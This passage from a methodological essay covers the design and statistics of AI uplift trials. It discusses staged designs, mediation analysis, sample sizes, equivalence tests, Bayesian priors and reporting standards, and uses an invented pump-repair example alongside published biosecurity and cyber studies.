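The laboratory trial had a gate of this kind because participants could attempt virus production only after growing cells successfully. Participants also chose which of the available tasks to work on, and the last task opened more than halfway through the trial. Hong and colleagues included all assigned participants in their analysis, which avoids the selection error. But the result for virus production combines any help AI gave with that task and any help it gave with growing cells, and they warn that the design can't cleanly isolate the effect of AI on a single task.

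### Starting everyone from the same input

Researchers can instead give every participant the same starting point for a stage. For execution, an engineer would write down the correct parts and settings, and all 100 people in each arm would attempt the repair. In the example, half of the 20 strong people and a tenth of the 80 weak people in each arm would succeed, for a success rate of 18% in both arms. The trial would correctly show that AI has no effect on execution.

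OpenAI's trial of GPT-4 came close to this design by asking a self-contained question about each of five stages. The method assumes that the standard input resembles what people would have when they reached that stage in real life. An engineer's notes are probably cleaner than a novice's, and people who skip the search miss what it would have taught them. Researchers could check how much these differences matter by preparing a second input with the gaps and errors typical of novices' notes.

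Each stage needs its own participants or an extra session, and experts have to prepare and verify the inputs. This extra work does not necessarily make the combined estimate more precise. Suppose researchers test the three stages from the success model on 100 new people per arm per stage, 600 in all, and the observed rates match the true ones. The 95% confidence interval around the ratio of 2.56 would run from about 1.1 to 6.2. A single trial of the whole task with 600 people would give a similar interval, about 1.1 to 5.9.

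Most of the uncertainty comes from execution, where only ten people in each arm succeed. If researchers assumed that AI has no effect on execution, they could test the two search stages on 400 people and get an interval from about 1.9 to 3.5. Nearly all of the added precision would come from the assumption, so they would need a good reason to make it.

These intervals use a standard approximation. For models with many stages, *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025) recommends Monte Carlo simulation, in which a computer draws a plausible value for every factor, combines the values, and repeats this many times to get a range for the overall result.

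### Randomising access at each stage

A trial can also let people work through the whole task while randomly assigning AI access separately for each stage. Some would have the assistant for searching only, some for execution only, some for both and some for neither. In the example, the success rates would be:

| | No AI for execution | AI for execution |
|---|---|---|
| **No AI for searching** | 10% | 10% |
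| **AI for searching** | 14% | 14% |

Access to AI during searching adds four points, and access during execution adds nothing. Every comparison includes everyone assigned to each group, whether or not they reached execution, which avoids the selection problem.

The design requires a clear, enforceable boundary between stages. A participant who knows that access will end after the search can ask how to fit the seal while the assistant is still available, and that help with execution will then count as help with searching. Researchers could limit this by not revealing the assignment for the next stage until it begins, or by checking the chat logs for questions about later work. The boundary is also artificial for tasks in which people alternate between reading and doing.

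The main drawback is that the trial may need more participants. If help at one stage does not change the value of help at the other, each comparison can use all the participants, so the trial needs no more people than an ordinary one. But testing whether the two kinds of help reinforce each other takes about four times as many people for an effect of the same size.

*Challenges in Statistics* (2025) describes a related approach, sequential randomisation, in which researchers make a second random assignment partway through. Here, they would assign AI access for execution only after people had passed the search. The comparison is fair because they randomise only people who have already reached that stage. But in the example, only 20 of the 100 people who searched without AI would reach execution, leaving ten in each group.

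### An arm that receives the information

A third arm that starts with complete, verified information, like the one needed to calculate the failure share, can also show how much of the possible benefit an assistant provides. In the example, the success rates would be 10% with the internet, 14% with AI and 18% with the information supplied. Researchers can then calculate the share of the gap that the assistant closed:

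share of the gap closed = (AI − internet only) ÷ (information supplied − internet only)

The result is (14 − 10) ÷ (18 − 10), or 50%, so the assistant provided half the benefit that perfect information would have given.

The calculation assumes that the assistant helps only by supplying information. If it also coached people through the repair, the share would be too high and could exceed 100%. Researchers should give every arm the same time and number of attempts for execution.

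A third arm increases the number of participants by half, and the estimated share is imprecise unless all three arms are large. With 80% power, detecting a difference between 10% and 18% takes about 290 people per arm, and detecting one between 10% and 14% takes about 1,030. For dangerous tasks, the verified information would be hazardous, so the third arm is practical only with a harmless substitute task.

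### The furthest stage each person reaches

Researchers who can't add arms can still use more of the data than the final success rate. Ordinal regression, the method that Hong and colleagues applied to the furthest step each person reached, keeps everyone in the comparison, including those who failed early. The usual version, a proportional-odds model, estimates a single odds ratio:

odds of reaching stage *k* or beyond with AI = odds ratio × the same odds without AI

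The model assumes that the odds ratio is the same for every stage *k*, which is not true in the example. The odds of getting past the search are 20 to 80 without AI and 60 to 40 with it, a ratio of 6. The odds of completing the task are 10 to 90 without AI and 14 to 86 with it, a ratio of about 1.5. A single estimate would fall somewhere between the two ratios, understating AI's effect on getting past the search and overstating its effect on completing the task.

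The method can detect progress even when few people finish the task. With 100 people per arm, a difference of 14 to 10 in how many finish could easily be due to chance, but a difference of 60 to 20 in how many get past the search stage would be hard to explain that way.

Pooling the odds ratios across stages requires no extra participants, only a list of stages in a fixed order. Researchers should set this list before seeing the results, and report the odds ratio at every stage beside the pooled figure. A pooled ratio of 3 that comes almost entirely from early stages gives little indication of how many more people would finish.

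### Mediation analysis and search logs

*Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* encourages researchers to collect data on how an assistant changes people's behaviour. Search logs and chat transcripts can provide this data, and researchers usually connect it to results with mediation analysis. This method divides the total effect into an indirect effect, which works through an intermediate variable called the mediator, and a direct effect, which is the rest. In an information-gathering trial, the mediator might be whether someone found the right information.

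A simple analysis gives the wrong answer in the selection example. According to the logs, AI raised the share of participants who passed the search from 20% to 60%. In the internet-only arm, half of those who passed went on to succeed, so an analyst might expect better information to raise the success rate by 40 × 0.5 = 20 percentage points. Since the total gain was only four points, the analyst would wrongly conclude that AI also lowered the success rate by 16 points in some other way.

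The mistake lies in the 50%, which comes from strong people. The 40 people whom the assistant brought through the search were weak, and only 10% of them succeeded. The logs don't reveal how often those 40 would have succeeded if someone had given them the same information without the assistant. The trial's results are compatible with many values:

| Assumed success of the 40 without AI at execution | Indirect effect | Direct effect |
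|---|---|---|
| 50% | +20 points | −16 points |
| 25% | +10 points | −6 points |
| 10% (the truth here) | +4 points | 0 |
| 0% | 0 | +4 points |

Each row adds up to the observed four-point gain. Random assignment makes the arms comparable, but people who found the information may still differ from those who didn't.

Mediation analysis usually deals with this by assuming sequential ignorability. *Causal Mediation and Sensitivity Analysis for Mixed-Scale Data* (2021) sets out the assumption's two parts. The first is that treatment assignment is unrelated to people's characteristics, which randomising the treatment guarantees. The second is that researchers have measured every common cause of the mediator and the outcome, which nobody can check. The paper's example is JOBS II, a study of job seekers. Its researchers did not randomise the mediator, which was people's confidence in their ability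 to look for work.

In an uplift trial, the common causes include care, persistence and general ability. Hong and colleagues measured general ability with a nonverbal reasoning test. In the internet-only arm, people with higher scores had higher odds of success at growing cells (odds ratio 1.95, 95% confidence interval 1.11 to 3.44). Adjusting for scores on such a test would make a mediation analysis more credible but would not account for persistence or care. The problem also grows with the number of mediators. *The Identification and Estimation of Direct and Indirect Effects in A/B Tests* (2019) extends the assumption to mediators that affect one another, as searching, checking and selecting do, but the assumption must then hold for each mediator.

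Researchers disagree about how far data can support the assumption. *Identification, Inference and Sensitivity Analysis for Causal Mediation Effects* (2010) argues that even a randomised experiment can't test it directly, so researchers must show how their conclusions change if it fails. The table above is a simple sensitivity analysis of this kind. *Testing identification in mediation and dynamic treatment models* (2024) introduces a test of conditions that would be sufficient for the assumption to hold, so researchers may sometimes be able to support it with data as well as argument.

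The usual definition of an indirect effect refers to a person who works without AI but has the information they would have found with it. *Extracting Mechanisms from Heterogeneous Effects* (2024) objects that no experiment can observe this, because the same person can't both have and not have the assistant. Researchers can come close by giving notes from the AI arm to new participants who have no assistant. That estimates the value of typical AI-assisted notes, which is slightly different but probably more useful.

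Logs are also a poor measure of what people learned. In the laboratory trial, participants in the AI arm ran fewer internet searches than those in the internet-only arm, presumably because the models replaced some searches, so people could find more information while searching less. Browsing histories may also include pages that participants opened but did not understand. A short test of the facts a task requires, given to everyone at the end of the search stage, would measure the mediator better, although the questions might alert people to facts they had missed.

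When researchers can't control the mediator, they can shift it with an encouragement design, which *Challenges in Statistics* also recommends. They randomly offer a prompt or reward, such as a bonus for finding the manufacturer's manual. Any resulting change in success is evidence about the manual's value, as long as the bonus doesn't also make people work harder on the repair. *Disentangling Causal Mechanisms in Conjoint Experiments Using Mediation* (2026) suggests that crossover designs could avoid one of the strong assumptions, but only if nothing carries over from one task to the next, which is hard to ensure in information gathering.

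### When the product formula gives the wrong answer

**Retries**, such as those possible on a practice range, reduce the benefit of a higher success rate per attempt. Suppose the rates of 50% and 80% for the two search stages apply to a single attempt, and people can make three independent attempts at each stage. They would then pass each search stage 87.5% of the time without AI and 99.2% with it. If execution stays at 10%, overall success rises from 7.7% to 9.8%, a ratio of 1.29 instead of 2.56. When people can retry, as in the laboratory trial, *p* should be the chance of passing a stage by the deadline, however many attempts that takes. This is still only approximate if people who fail at execution go back and search again, because the stages then share the same limited time.

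If researchers measure the stages separately, multiplying the pass rates can mislead when skill at one stage is correlated with skill at the other. In the selection example, 20% of the internet-only arm and 60% of the AI arm pass the search, and 18% of everyone can execute when given the right information. Multiplying gives 3.6% and 10.8%, a ratio of 3. The true figures are 10% and 14%, a ratio of 1.4. The products are too low because people who pass the search are more likely than average to be good at execution. They exaggerate the ratio because this is not true of the additional people who pass with AI. Multiplying within each skill group and then averaging across groups gives the right answer, but requires a good measure of skill.

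Hong and colleagues allowed for some of this when they planned their trial by assuming a correlation of 0.40 between success at growing cells and success at producing a virus. Compared with simple multiplication, this raised the expected rate of completing all three core tasks from 13.0% to 18.8% without AI and from 31.2% to 40.4% with it. The trial's results were proportionally further from the simple product. Multiplying the observed success rates for the three tasks gives about 1.2% for the internet-only arm and 2.0% for the AI arm, but 6.6% and 5.2% of participants completed all three. An estimate based only on the separate rates would have given a risk ratio of about 1.6, but the observed ratio was 0.79. Some of the correlation came from the gate between the tasks, and some probably came from differences in participants' ability and effort.

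**Errors carried forward** make the pass rate for a search stage look too high. Suppose 80% of the AI arm appears to pass each search stage, but a quarter of the passing answers contain an unnoticed error that makes execution impossible. The true pass rate for each stage is then 60%, and overall success is 3.6% instead of 6.4%. If the internet-only arm makes no such errors, the ratio of the AI arm's success rate to the internet-only arm's falls from 2.56 to 1.44. Testing execution with a correct standard input would not reveal these errors. Researchers should have an expert check the answers at the end of each search stage without telling participants the result, and should count answers that passed but were wrong separately.

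The best check on a combined estimate is a result for the whole task. Anterola and colleagues had a combined estimate and a whole-task result for one type of cyber attack. Multiplying their estimates for eight phases gave a success rate of 8.4%, but Claude Mythos Preview's success rate on AISI's 32-step practice range was 60%. They left the sevenfold gap as an open question and used the 60% in an illustrative calculation of harm, where it accounts for $18 billion of additional damage a year. Using 8.4% would have given about $2.5 billion.

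Part of the gap arises because the practice range starts from a fixed entry point, whereas the phase estimates include only a 60% chance of gaining entry. Leaving that phase out raises the product to about 14%, still less than a quarter of the observed rate. The phase estimates were also adapted from a model of ransomware attacks on small and medium-sized businesses, and the AI may have been able to retry steps that failed. Since the chain rule is exact, at least some of the phase estimates must be wrong for the practice range, though they may be more accurate for real attacks.

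Trials that grade written plans could make the same check with little extra work. Technical experts in the study by Gupta and colleagues already estimated each element's chance of success, given the earlier ones, and the whole plan's chance of delivery. If an expert gave each of five elements a 70% chance, the product would be about 17%. If the same expert gave the whole plan a 40% chance, the estimates would contradict each other, and researchers could ask for an explanation before relying on either figure.

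## How to read a small or uncertain gain

Most gains measured so far in uplift trials are small, uncertain or both. An estimate near zero can mean that the assistant makes no important difference, or that the trial had too few people to detect one. It can also mean that the effect is real but small, or that the scoring scale or time limit hid a large one.

### Four results that look alike

Suppose that researchers run four trials of the pump repair, again with invented numbers, and that 5 percentage points is the smallest gain that would matter:

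| Explanation | People per arm | Internet-only arm | AI arm | Gain in points (95% confidence interval) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No important effect | 2,000 | 20% | 21% | 1.0 (−1.5 to 3.5) |
| Too little data | 100 | 20% | 21% | 1.0 (−10.2 to 12.2) |
| Hidden effect | 2,000 | 0.5% | 0.7% | 0.2 (−0.3 to 0.7) |
| Small real effect | 8,000 | 20% | 22% | 2.0 (0.7 to 3.3) |

The confidence interval distinguishes three of the four cases. If it includes zero and lies entirely below 5 points, the trial has ruled out an important gain but hasn't shown any gain. If it includes both zero and 5 points, the trial has too little data to tell no gain from an important one. If it lies entirely between zero and 5 points, the effect is real but small.

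A narrow interval doesn't rule out an effect that a short time limit has hidden. The interval in the third row is narrow, but participants had only two hours, so almost nobody finished. That was too little time for the assistant to make a difference. Similarly, in the 20-fact example, an assistant that tripled the speed of search made almost no difference within five hours.

If the success rate is near 0% or 100% in both arms, the trial may have had too little room to show a difference. Researchers can then look at outcomes that leave more room, such as time to completion or the furthest step reached, both of which suggested some benefit in the laboratory trial by Hong and colleagues. The most direct way to test for this problem is to add a third arm that receives the folder of correct parts, settings and instructions. If this arm does no better than the internet-only arm within two hours,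 the trial could not have detected help with information gathering, however good the assistant was.

### How many people it takes

Let *p*₁ and *p*₂ be the success rates in the two arms. With 80% power and a two-sided significance threshold of 5%, the approximate number of people needed in each arm is:

*n* = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)] ÷ (*p*₂ − *p*₁)²

The 1.96 comes from the significance threshold and the 0.84 from the power. For a rise from 5% to 10%, the formula gives 7.85 × (0.0475 + 0.09) ÷ 0.0025, or about 430 people per arm. A trial with 110 participants in total, the median in the studies Paskov and colleagues covered, would detect this increase only about one time in six.

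Two recent papers recommend stricter standards to guard against different errors. *Evaluating Human-AI Safety* treats a missed danger as worse than a false alarm and recommends at least 95% power at the usual 5% significance threshold. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* recommends a threshold of 0.5% for new causal claims, because false positives could set bad precedents in a young field.

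| Rise in success rate | 80% power, 5% threshold | 95% power, 5% threshold | 80% power, 0.5% threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% to 6% | 8,200 per arm | 13,500 | 13,800 |
| 5% to 7.5% | 1,470 | 2,430 | 2,490 |
| 5% to 10% | 430 | 715 | 730 |
| 5% to 25% | 46 | 76 | 78 |

A trial needs almost the same number of people to reach 95% power as it does to keep 80% power under a 0.5% significance threshold. For a trial meant to detect danger, 95% power is the better use of those people. Applying the 0.5% threshold to a trial with 430 people per arm would cut its power to detect a doubling from 80% to about 50%.

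The choice of target effect matters even more. *Evaluating Human-AI Safety* gives a fivefold improvement as an example of the smallest effect that would raise a safety concern. Detecting that improvement from a starting rate of 5% requires only 76 people per arm. But a trial of that size would have about a 22% chance of detecting a doubling, so it suits only a policy under which a doubling is acceptable.

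Researchers should calculate power for an effect they choose in advance, not for the effect they observed. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) omits this "observed power" because it follows directly from the P value and adds no evidence about a null result. For example, a result with a P value of exactly 0.05 always has an observed power of about 50%.

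### Showing that a gain is too small to matter

Failing to find a difference doesn't show that there is none, since small trials fail to find differences all the time. Equivalence testing requires positive evidence. Researchers first set a margin, the smallest effect that matters, and then run two one-sided tests. One asks whether the data rule out a gain as large as the margin, and the other whether they rule out a loss that large. Passing both at the 5% level is the same as having a 90% confidence interval that lies entirely within the margin. (The interval is 90% because each test leaves 5% at one end.)

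Whether a small effect counts as equivalent to zero depends on the margin. *Do job seekers value procedure in AI hiring only for error correction?* (2026), a survey experiment, tested whether people valued five safeguards differently as a hiring system's error rate rose. Four of the five changes counted as equivalent to zero with the preregistered margin of 0.05 in either direction, but only two did with a margin of 0.03. Researchers who set the margin after seeing the data can therefore often pick one that gives the conclusion they want.

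*Open-Weight Masked Introspection* (2026), a study of language models, avoids this by reporting the tightest margin its data support. For a misuse trial, where only the upper limit matters, this would be:

largest gain not ruled out = estimated gain + 1.645 × standard error

In the pump trials, an observed gain of 1 point rules out gains above 3.1 points with 2,000 people per arm, but only those above 10.4 points with 100 per arm. Readers can compare these limits with whatever margin they consider important. In the laboratory trial, the 95% interval for the main outcome reached +6.9 points, so the trial did not rule out a doubling of the internet-only arm's success rate.

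Ruling out small gains takes large trials. Suppose the success rate is 5% and the assistant makes no difference. A trial would need about 235 people per arm to have an 80% chance of ruling out a 5-percentage-point gain, and about 1,470 per arm to have the same chance of ruling out a 2-point gain.

### What a Bayesian interval adds

A 95% confidence interval comes from a procedure that captures the true effect in 95% of repeated trials. Decision-makers usually want the probability that the effect exceeds some threshold, such as 5 points, which the interval doesn't give. A Bayesian analysis gives that probability, but it needs a prior, a statement of how likely each effect size seemed before the trial.

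Suppose 14 of 140 people succeed with the internet (10%) and 21 of 140 with AI (15%). The difference isn't statistically significant. Three priors lead to different conclusions:

| Prior belief about the gain | 95% credible interval | Chance of any gain | Chance of more than 5 points |
|---|---|---|---|
| No view (all gains equally likely) | −2.7 to 12.7 points | 90% | 50% |
| Probably between −6 and +6 points | −2.8 to 6.5 | 78% | 9% |
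| Probably between −1 and +11 points | 0.3 to 9.7 | 98% | 50% |

Some gain is likely in all three analyses, but the probability of an important one ranges from 9% to 50%. The trial is too small to settle a disagreement that existed before it began, so a report should show the results under several reasonable priors. It should also give the probability that the gain exceeds the smallest effect that matters, because a high probability of some gain, like the 86% in the pooled analysis of the laboratory tasks, doesn't show that the gain is important.

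### Many outcomes

Correcting for many outcomes requires more participants. A Bonferroni correction for ten outcomes lowers the significance threshold from 5% to 0.5%, and detecting the doubling then takes 730 people per arm rather than 430. If the number of participants is fixed, the correction makes the trial more likely to miss a real danger.

*Evaluating Human-AI Safety* recommends correcting P values leniently and reporting the corrected and uncorrected values side by side, with full effect sizes and intervals.

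Corrections for multiple testing protect against false alarms but not false reassurance. If a company declares a model safe only when equivalence tests rule out an important gain on every outcome, each test can use the ordinary 5% threshold. A model with an important gain on any outcome would then have at most a 5% chance of being declared safe, but a harmless model would often fail too. With five independent outcomes and 80% power on each, a harmless model would pass all five tests only about a third of the time.

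### Why small trials overstate the gains they find

A small trial can reach statistical significance only if the observed gain is large. Suppose the true rise is again from 5% to 10%, a gain of 5 points:

| People per arm | Chance of a significant result | Smallest significant gain | Average significant gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 27% | 7.3 points | 9.5 points |
| 200 | 48% | 5.1 points | 7.2 points |
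| 430 | 80% | 3.5 points | 5.6 points |

With 100 people per arm, a trial can reach significance only if it overestimates the true gain. Significant trials report nearly twice the true gain on average, because luck favoured the AI arm in those trials. Statisticians call this the winner's curse. The estimates are right on average across all trials, so the bias comes from looking only at the significant ones. Picking the best of several outcomes or models also inflates the estimate.

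*Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* cites evidence that replications in the social and behavioural sciences typically find less than half the original effect. The winner's curse probably explains some of this, along with selective publication and flexible analysis. Anyone planning a follow-up should therefore not base its sample size on a striking pilot result. If a trial with 100 people per arm reported a rise from 5% to 14.5%, a follow-up designed to detect that rise would need about 150 people per arm, but detecting the smaller true rise would take 430.

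The guidelines suggest planning for a standardised effect (the difference in scores divided by their spread) of 0.3 to 0.4 when a field has no benchmarks of its own. But a rise in the success rate from 5% to 10% is a standardised effect of only about 0.2, so a trial planned this way could easily miss a doubling of a low success rate.

### What size of gain matters

The importance of a gain depends on how many people might try and how much harm a success would do:

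extra harm = number of people who try × rise in success rate × harm per success

The numbers below are invented, and harm is in arbitrary units:

| Group | People who try | Success rate, without and with AI | Risk ratio | Extra successes | Harm per success | Extra harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Novices | 1,000 | 0.1% → 0.3% | 3.0 | 2 | 1 | 2 |
| Trained individuals | 50 | 10% → 16% | 1.6 | 3 | 1 | 3 |
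| Expert teams | 2 | 50% → 60% | 1.2 | 0.2 | 20 | 4 |

Ranking the groups by risk ratio gives the opposite order to ranking them by extra harm. Only the rise in the success rate comes from a trial. The number of people who might try and the harm they could do have to come from sources such as intelligence assessments or historical cases, and both are very uncertain.

The assistant may also change how many people try. If it made the task look feasible and 2,000 novices tried instead of 1,000, successes would rise from one to six, an increase of five rather than two. Uplift trials can't measure this effect on how many people try, because researchers recruit the participants and ask them to try.

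The same formula can set the smallest gain that matters. If a government would tolerate at most one extra success among the 50 trained individuals, the margin is 1 ÷ 50, or 2 percentage points. With a starting rate of 10%, ruling out a gain that large would take about 2,800 people per arm, even if the assistant made no difference. Trials of ordinary size can't rule out a 2-point gain, so decisions have to draw on other evidence too.

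*Evaluating Human-AI Safety* recommends the uplift ratio, performance with AI divided by performance without it, as the main measure. If nobody succeeds without AI, the ratio is infinite, which the paper treats as a sign of a new capability deserving the closest scrutiny. A new capability would deserve it, but a small trial can't establish that success was impossible without AI. If no one in an internet-only arm of 50 people succeeds, the true success rate could be as high as about 6%. Suppose it is 2% in both arms, so that AI makes no difference. In about 23% of such trials, nobody in the internet-only arm would succeed and at least one person in the AI arm would, producing a false warning.

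### Why a cut-off on a rating scale has no constant meaning

When graders score written plans, a rise of one point can mean very different things at different places on the scale. Suppose researchers knew how often plans with each score would succeed:

| Change in rating | Chance of success | Extra successes per 1,000 attempts |
|---|---|---|
| 2 to 3 | 0.1% → 0.2% | 1 |
| 5 to 6 | 5% → 15% | 100 |
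| 8 to 9 | 60% → 65% | 50 |

Under a rule that requires action for any gain of one point, these three changes would count as equal. A gain of 0.9 points in the middle of the scale would not require action, even though it could be far more dangerous than a one-point gain at the bottom. For example, we can't tell whether OpenAI's gain of 0.88 points among experts is safe or dangerous unless we know how its scores relate to success.

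An average also doesn't show how the gain was spread across plans. A one-point rise could mean that every plan improved slightly, or that one plan in ten went from hopeless to workable.

Gupta and colleagues set their cut-off at 10% of each metric's range. Their metrics for likelihood of success run from 0 to 100%, so the cut-off for those is 10 percentage points. A rise from 1% to 10% would fall short because it is only 9 points, even though it is tenfold, while a rise from 50% to 60% would qualify. Their framework counts only scenarios intended to cause at least 100 casualties, but it applies the same cut-off to a plan that could harm 100 people as to one that could harm 100,000.

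Another problem with ratios of scores, which Anthropic used for its limits of 2.8 and 5, is that they depend on where the scale starts. If average scores rise from 3.0 to 4.5 on a scale from 1 to 9, the ratio is 1.5. Relabelling that scale as 0 to 8 changes the scores to 2.0 and 3.5 and the ratio to 1.75, although the plans are the same.

Researchers could calibrate a scale on harmless tasks. For the pump, technicians could follow a sample of the written plans exactly and record how often plans with each score work. Researchers could then set a cut-off in extra successes instead of points. The calibration might not carry over to a dangerous task, but it would show whether equal steps on the scale correspond to similar changes in the success rate on the harmless one.

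### A laboratory pilot with ten people

*Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (Romero-Severson, Harvey and colleagues, 2025) reports a pilot at Los Alamos National Laboratory in the United States. Ten employees with no laboratory experience attempted a common three-day procedure with harmless materials. The researchers randomly assigned five to use the internet alone and five to use the internet and ChatGPT o1, an OpenAI reasoning model. Each person had up to two attempts.

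| Outcome | Internet only | Internet and ChatGPT |
|---|---|---|
| Passed day one, first attempt | 4 of 5 | 5 of 5 |
| Passed day two, among those who reached it | 1 of 4 | 3 of 5 |
| Completed all three days, first attempt | 1 of 5 | 3 of 5 |
| Completed all three days, within two attempts | 3 of 5 | 4 of 5 |
| Instrument confirmed the product | 2 of 5 | 3 of 5 |

The results are consistent with uplift, as the researchers say, but also with no uplift. Even if ChatGPT made no difference, a gap in its favour at least as large as the one on the first attempt would occur about 26% of the time. With five people per arm, only a gap of four or more could be statistically significant.

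Experts also helped anyone who got stuck, and gave brief guidance before a second attempt. The final success rates therefore show how people did with the internet or ChatGPT plus some expert help. Romero-Severson and colleagues acknowledge that this may be why people without AI did so well. They say the task had low resolving power, meaning that too many people could complete it without AI for the trial to reveal uplift.

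One suggestion for future trials is to use a realistic task with added obstacles that people without AI might struggle to diagnose, such as limited time or mislabelled samples. A harder task can help, but choosing obstacles because AI is likely to overcome them would bias the trial towards finding uplift. The obstacles should be ones that the people of concern would face.

More broadly, the paper argues that uplift studies should seek "description over power" because people and settings vary too much, and outcomes are too hard to measure, for formal hypothesis tests to make sense. It favors recording many measurements and closely observing how people use the assistant instead.

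In their pilot work, the researchers found problems by observing users. In early sessions, a version of ChatGPT that worked with video and audio often gave instructions to press a red button on equipment that had none. This seemed to stop when the researchers switched to o1, but users then complained that its long answers slowed them down. Finding such problems doesn't take many people. If a problem affects 30% of users, watching five users gives an 83% chance of seeing it at least once.

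A descriptive account can't show whether the problems outweigh the benefits, though. Only people with ChatGPT could receive its false instructions, yet more of them finished on the first attempt than people without it. Because people vary, trials should randomise and recruit more of them, so that the differences average out. Romero-Severson and colleagues also argue that regulators and designers don't currently need a single yes-or-no answer. But AI companies use uplift results to decide which safeguards a model needs, so they need to know whether a difference could be due to chance.

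Their rule of thumb for sample size has a similar weakness. It sets the number of people in the AI arm at one divided by the chance that an attacker would give up after a failure, so a 1% chance implies 100 people. The reasoning may be that 100 people trying once resemble one determined person trying 100 times, although that person would learn from each failure. The researchers also want to detect successes that happen about 1% of the time, but with 100 people the chance of seeing at least one is only 63%. Reaching 95% would take about 300 people. Even then, a success would show uplift only when compared with the results of people who had no AI.

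A pilot is right to aim for description, but a large trial can also provide it by logging what people do at each step. The paper accepts that larger studies are more informative, all else being equal, and recommends one or more large experiments to find where uplift occurs.

### Regular trials alongside benchmarks

Romero-Severson and colleagues would use those experiments to design benchmarks that developers can run cheaply on every new model. In a post for METR, Righetti makes a related case for running trials about every six months. Companies used to cite models' low scores on biology benchmarks as evidence that risk was low, but that stopped working once models began to outscore experts. OpenAI's o3, for instance, beat 94% of virologists on troubleshooting questions in their own specialties. A high score doesn't show how much a novice would gain, so benchmarks alone can no longer show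 whether risk is high or low.

Regular trials would also build on a known baseline. Before the laboratory trial, experts disagreed about how many novices would succeed without AI. Righetti argues that now that there is an estimate, 6.6%, a later trial that found a gain of, say, 15 percentage points would be easier to interpret. Detecting a gain that large would take about 80 people per arm, roughly the size of the original trial.

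Regular trials with 77 people per arm are better at catching a large jump than at measuring a slow rise. Detecting a rise from 5% to 10% requires 430 people per arm, which would take six trials, or about three years, to accumulate. By then the models would have changed several times, so a pooled estimate would not describe any single model.

*Evaluating Human-AI Safety* proposes using past trials to predict uplift from benchmark scores:

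predicted uplift = *b*₁ × score on benchmark 1 + *b*₂ × score on benchmark 2 + …

Researchers would estimate the weights *b* from earlier models and run a new trial as a spot check or when the prediction crossed a threshold. This fits Righetti's proposal, but two trials a year would provide only six results in three years, unless each trial tested several models. Researchers can't reliably estimate weights for several benchmarks from six imprecise results, especially because scores on different benchmarks tend to rise together.

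Righetti also wants companies to think in advance about which results would trigger safeguards, and to develop those safeguards before a trial shows they are needed, because they can take months to build. This matters most when a gain is uncertain, because a company with safeguards ready can act on a 30% chance of an important gain, while one that has to start from scratch will be tempted to wait for proof.

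### Novices or experts

Some critics of the laboratory trial think it studied the wrong people. They argue that experts will benefit from a better model first, because they know what to ask and can recognise a good answer. By the time novices succeed, people with partial training would have been using the same capabilities for some time, so novice uplift would be a late warning. Past attackers have also included trained people. The FBI concluded that a researcher at a US biodefence laboratory carried out the 2001 letter attacks.

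One argument for taking a small gain among novices seriously is that they far outnumber trained people. Suppose one adult in a million would attempt mass harm, in a country with 250 million adults of whom 250,000 have advanced training in biology. That gives about 250 potential attackers without the training and 0.25 with it. If AI raised the trained group's success rate by 10 percentage points, a rise of 0.01 points among novices would produce as many extra successes. If each success by a trained attacker did ten times as much harm, the novices' rate would have to rise by 0.1 points to produce as much extra harm.

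This calculation assumes that intent is equally common in both groups, but nobody knows whether it is. It also shows why trials can't settle the dispute, since no feasible trial could detect a rise of 0.1 points. Another reply is that many experts already have the knowledge and laboratory access they need, so AI has less to add.

The evidence on who benefits first is mixed. In OpenAI's trial, experts gained more than students, but the experts had a less restricted model. In the study by Basque and colleagues, novices became faster at understanding unfamiliar programs, while experts showed no significant change. But that task was within the experts' abilities, and the critics are concerned with work at the edge of what experts can do.

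*Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026) distinguishes several groups. Lone actors mainly gain information and help with troubleshooting, while organised groups can combine that help with skills and equipment they already have. Insiders are a separate danger because they can bypass authorisation and monitoring. State programmes may gain little in relative terms, but because of their resources, a modest improvement could matter more in absolute terms. The paper recommends reporting uplift separately for each group, which is sounder than using one group to represent them all.

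Righetti agrees that pilots of expert trials should begin now, but expects expert trials to be much harder to run than novice trials. Experts are hard to recruit, success at new research is hard to define, and the work needs stricter oversight. Experts also differ greatly from one another, so a crossover design with matched tasks could greatly reduce the number of participants needed. Novice trials remain useful because they address the threat that many company policies describe, but a null result for novices shouldn't reassure anyone about trained users.

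### What a report should disclose

The 28 criteria in STREAM, the reporting standard by McCaslin and colleagues, apply only to benchmark tests. An appendix gives provisional advice on uplift studies, based on interviews with people who have run them. *Principles and Guidelines* covers randomised trials directly.

| Topic | STREAM's provisional advice | 2026 trial guidelines |
|---|---|---|
| Task | How researchers chose and designed it, and whether they consulted experts | One main outcome, with the expected mechanism and ways it could fail |
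| Participants | Intended population, recruitment, education and experience | The same, plus every exclusion with its reason |
| Assistant | Models, safeguards, added tools and training | Exact version, settings and prompts |
| Breaking the rules | Preventive measures and notable cases | Actual use of AI in both arms |
| Size of effect | What the study has the power to show | Smallest detectable effect, smallest effect of practical importance, intervals and exact P values |
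| Independence | Not covered for uplift studies | Funding, support from AI companies and control over publication |

Some of STREAM's benchmark criteria would also improve reports of small gains. Under these criteria, a developer states which results would show that a model has or lacks a dangerous capability, whether it set those thresholds in advance, and how long it had to interpret the results before release. The developer also reports any notable disagreement about what the results mean. For example, a report should say if three of eight team members thought a small gain was dangerous.

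The guidelines describe four levels of openness. Researchers first disclose whether they followed each practice, then share their data and materials, then have an independent party verify that these are complete. At the fourth level, others repeat the work by rerunning the analysis, trying different analyses or recruiting new participants. The guidelines cite evidence that 74% of reanalyses reach the same broad conclusion as the original study, but only 34% closely match its numerical estimate. The lower figure matters when a decision depends on whether a gain is 3 points or 6.

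McCaslin and colleagues call their advice on uplift studies preliminary, and the guidelines have not been piloted or systematically reviewed by the community, so neither document is a settled standard. Under the guidelines, researchers should relate an effect to its scale of application and to how critical the task is. In a misuse trial, this would mean stating how many people might attempt the misuse and how much harm a success could do, so that readers could replace those assumptions with their own.

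Developers also can't publish everything when the data could help an attacker. STREAM lets a developer withhold sensitive details from the public report if the developer gives them to an independent body, such as a government AI institute, and publishes a statement from that body. *Evaluating Human-AI Safety* similarly proposes that these institutes host secure registries, where outside reviewers could check a trial's methods and planned analysis before the trial begins.
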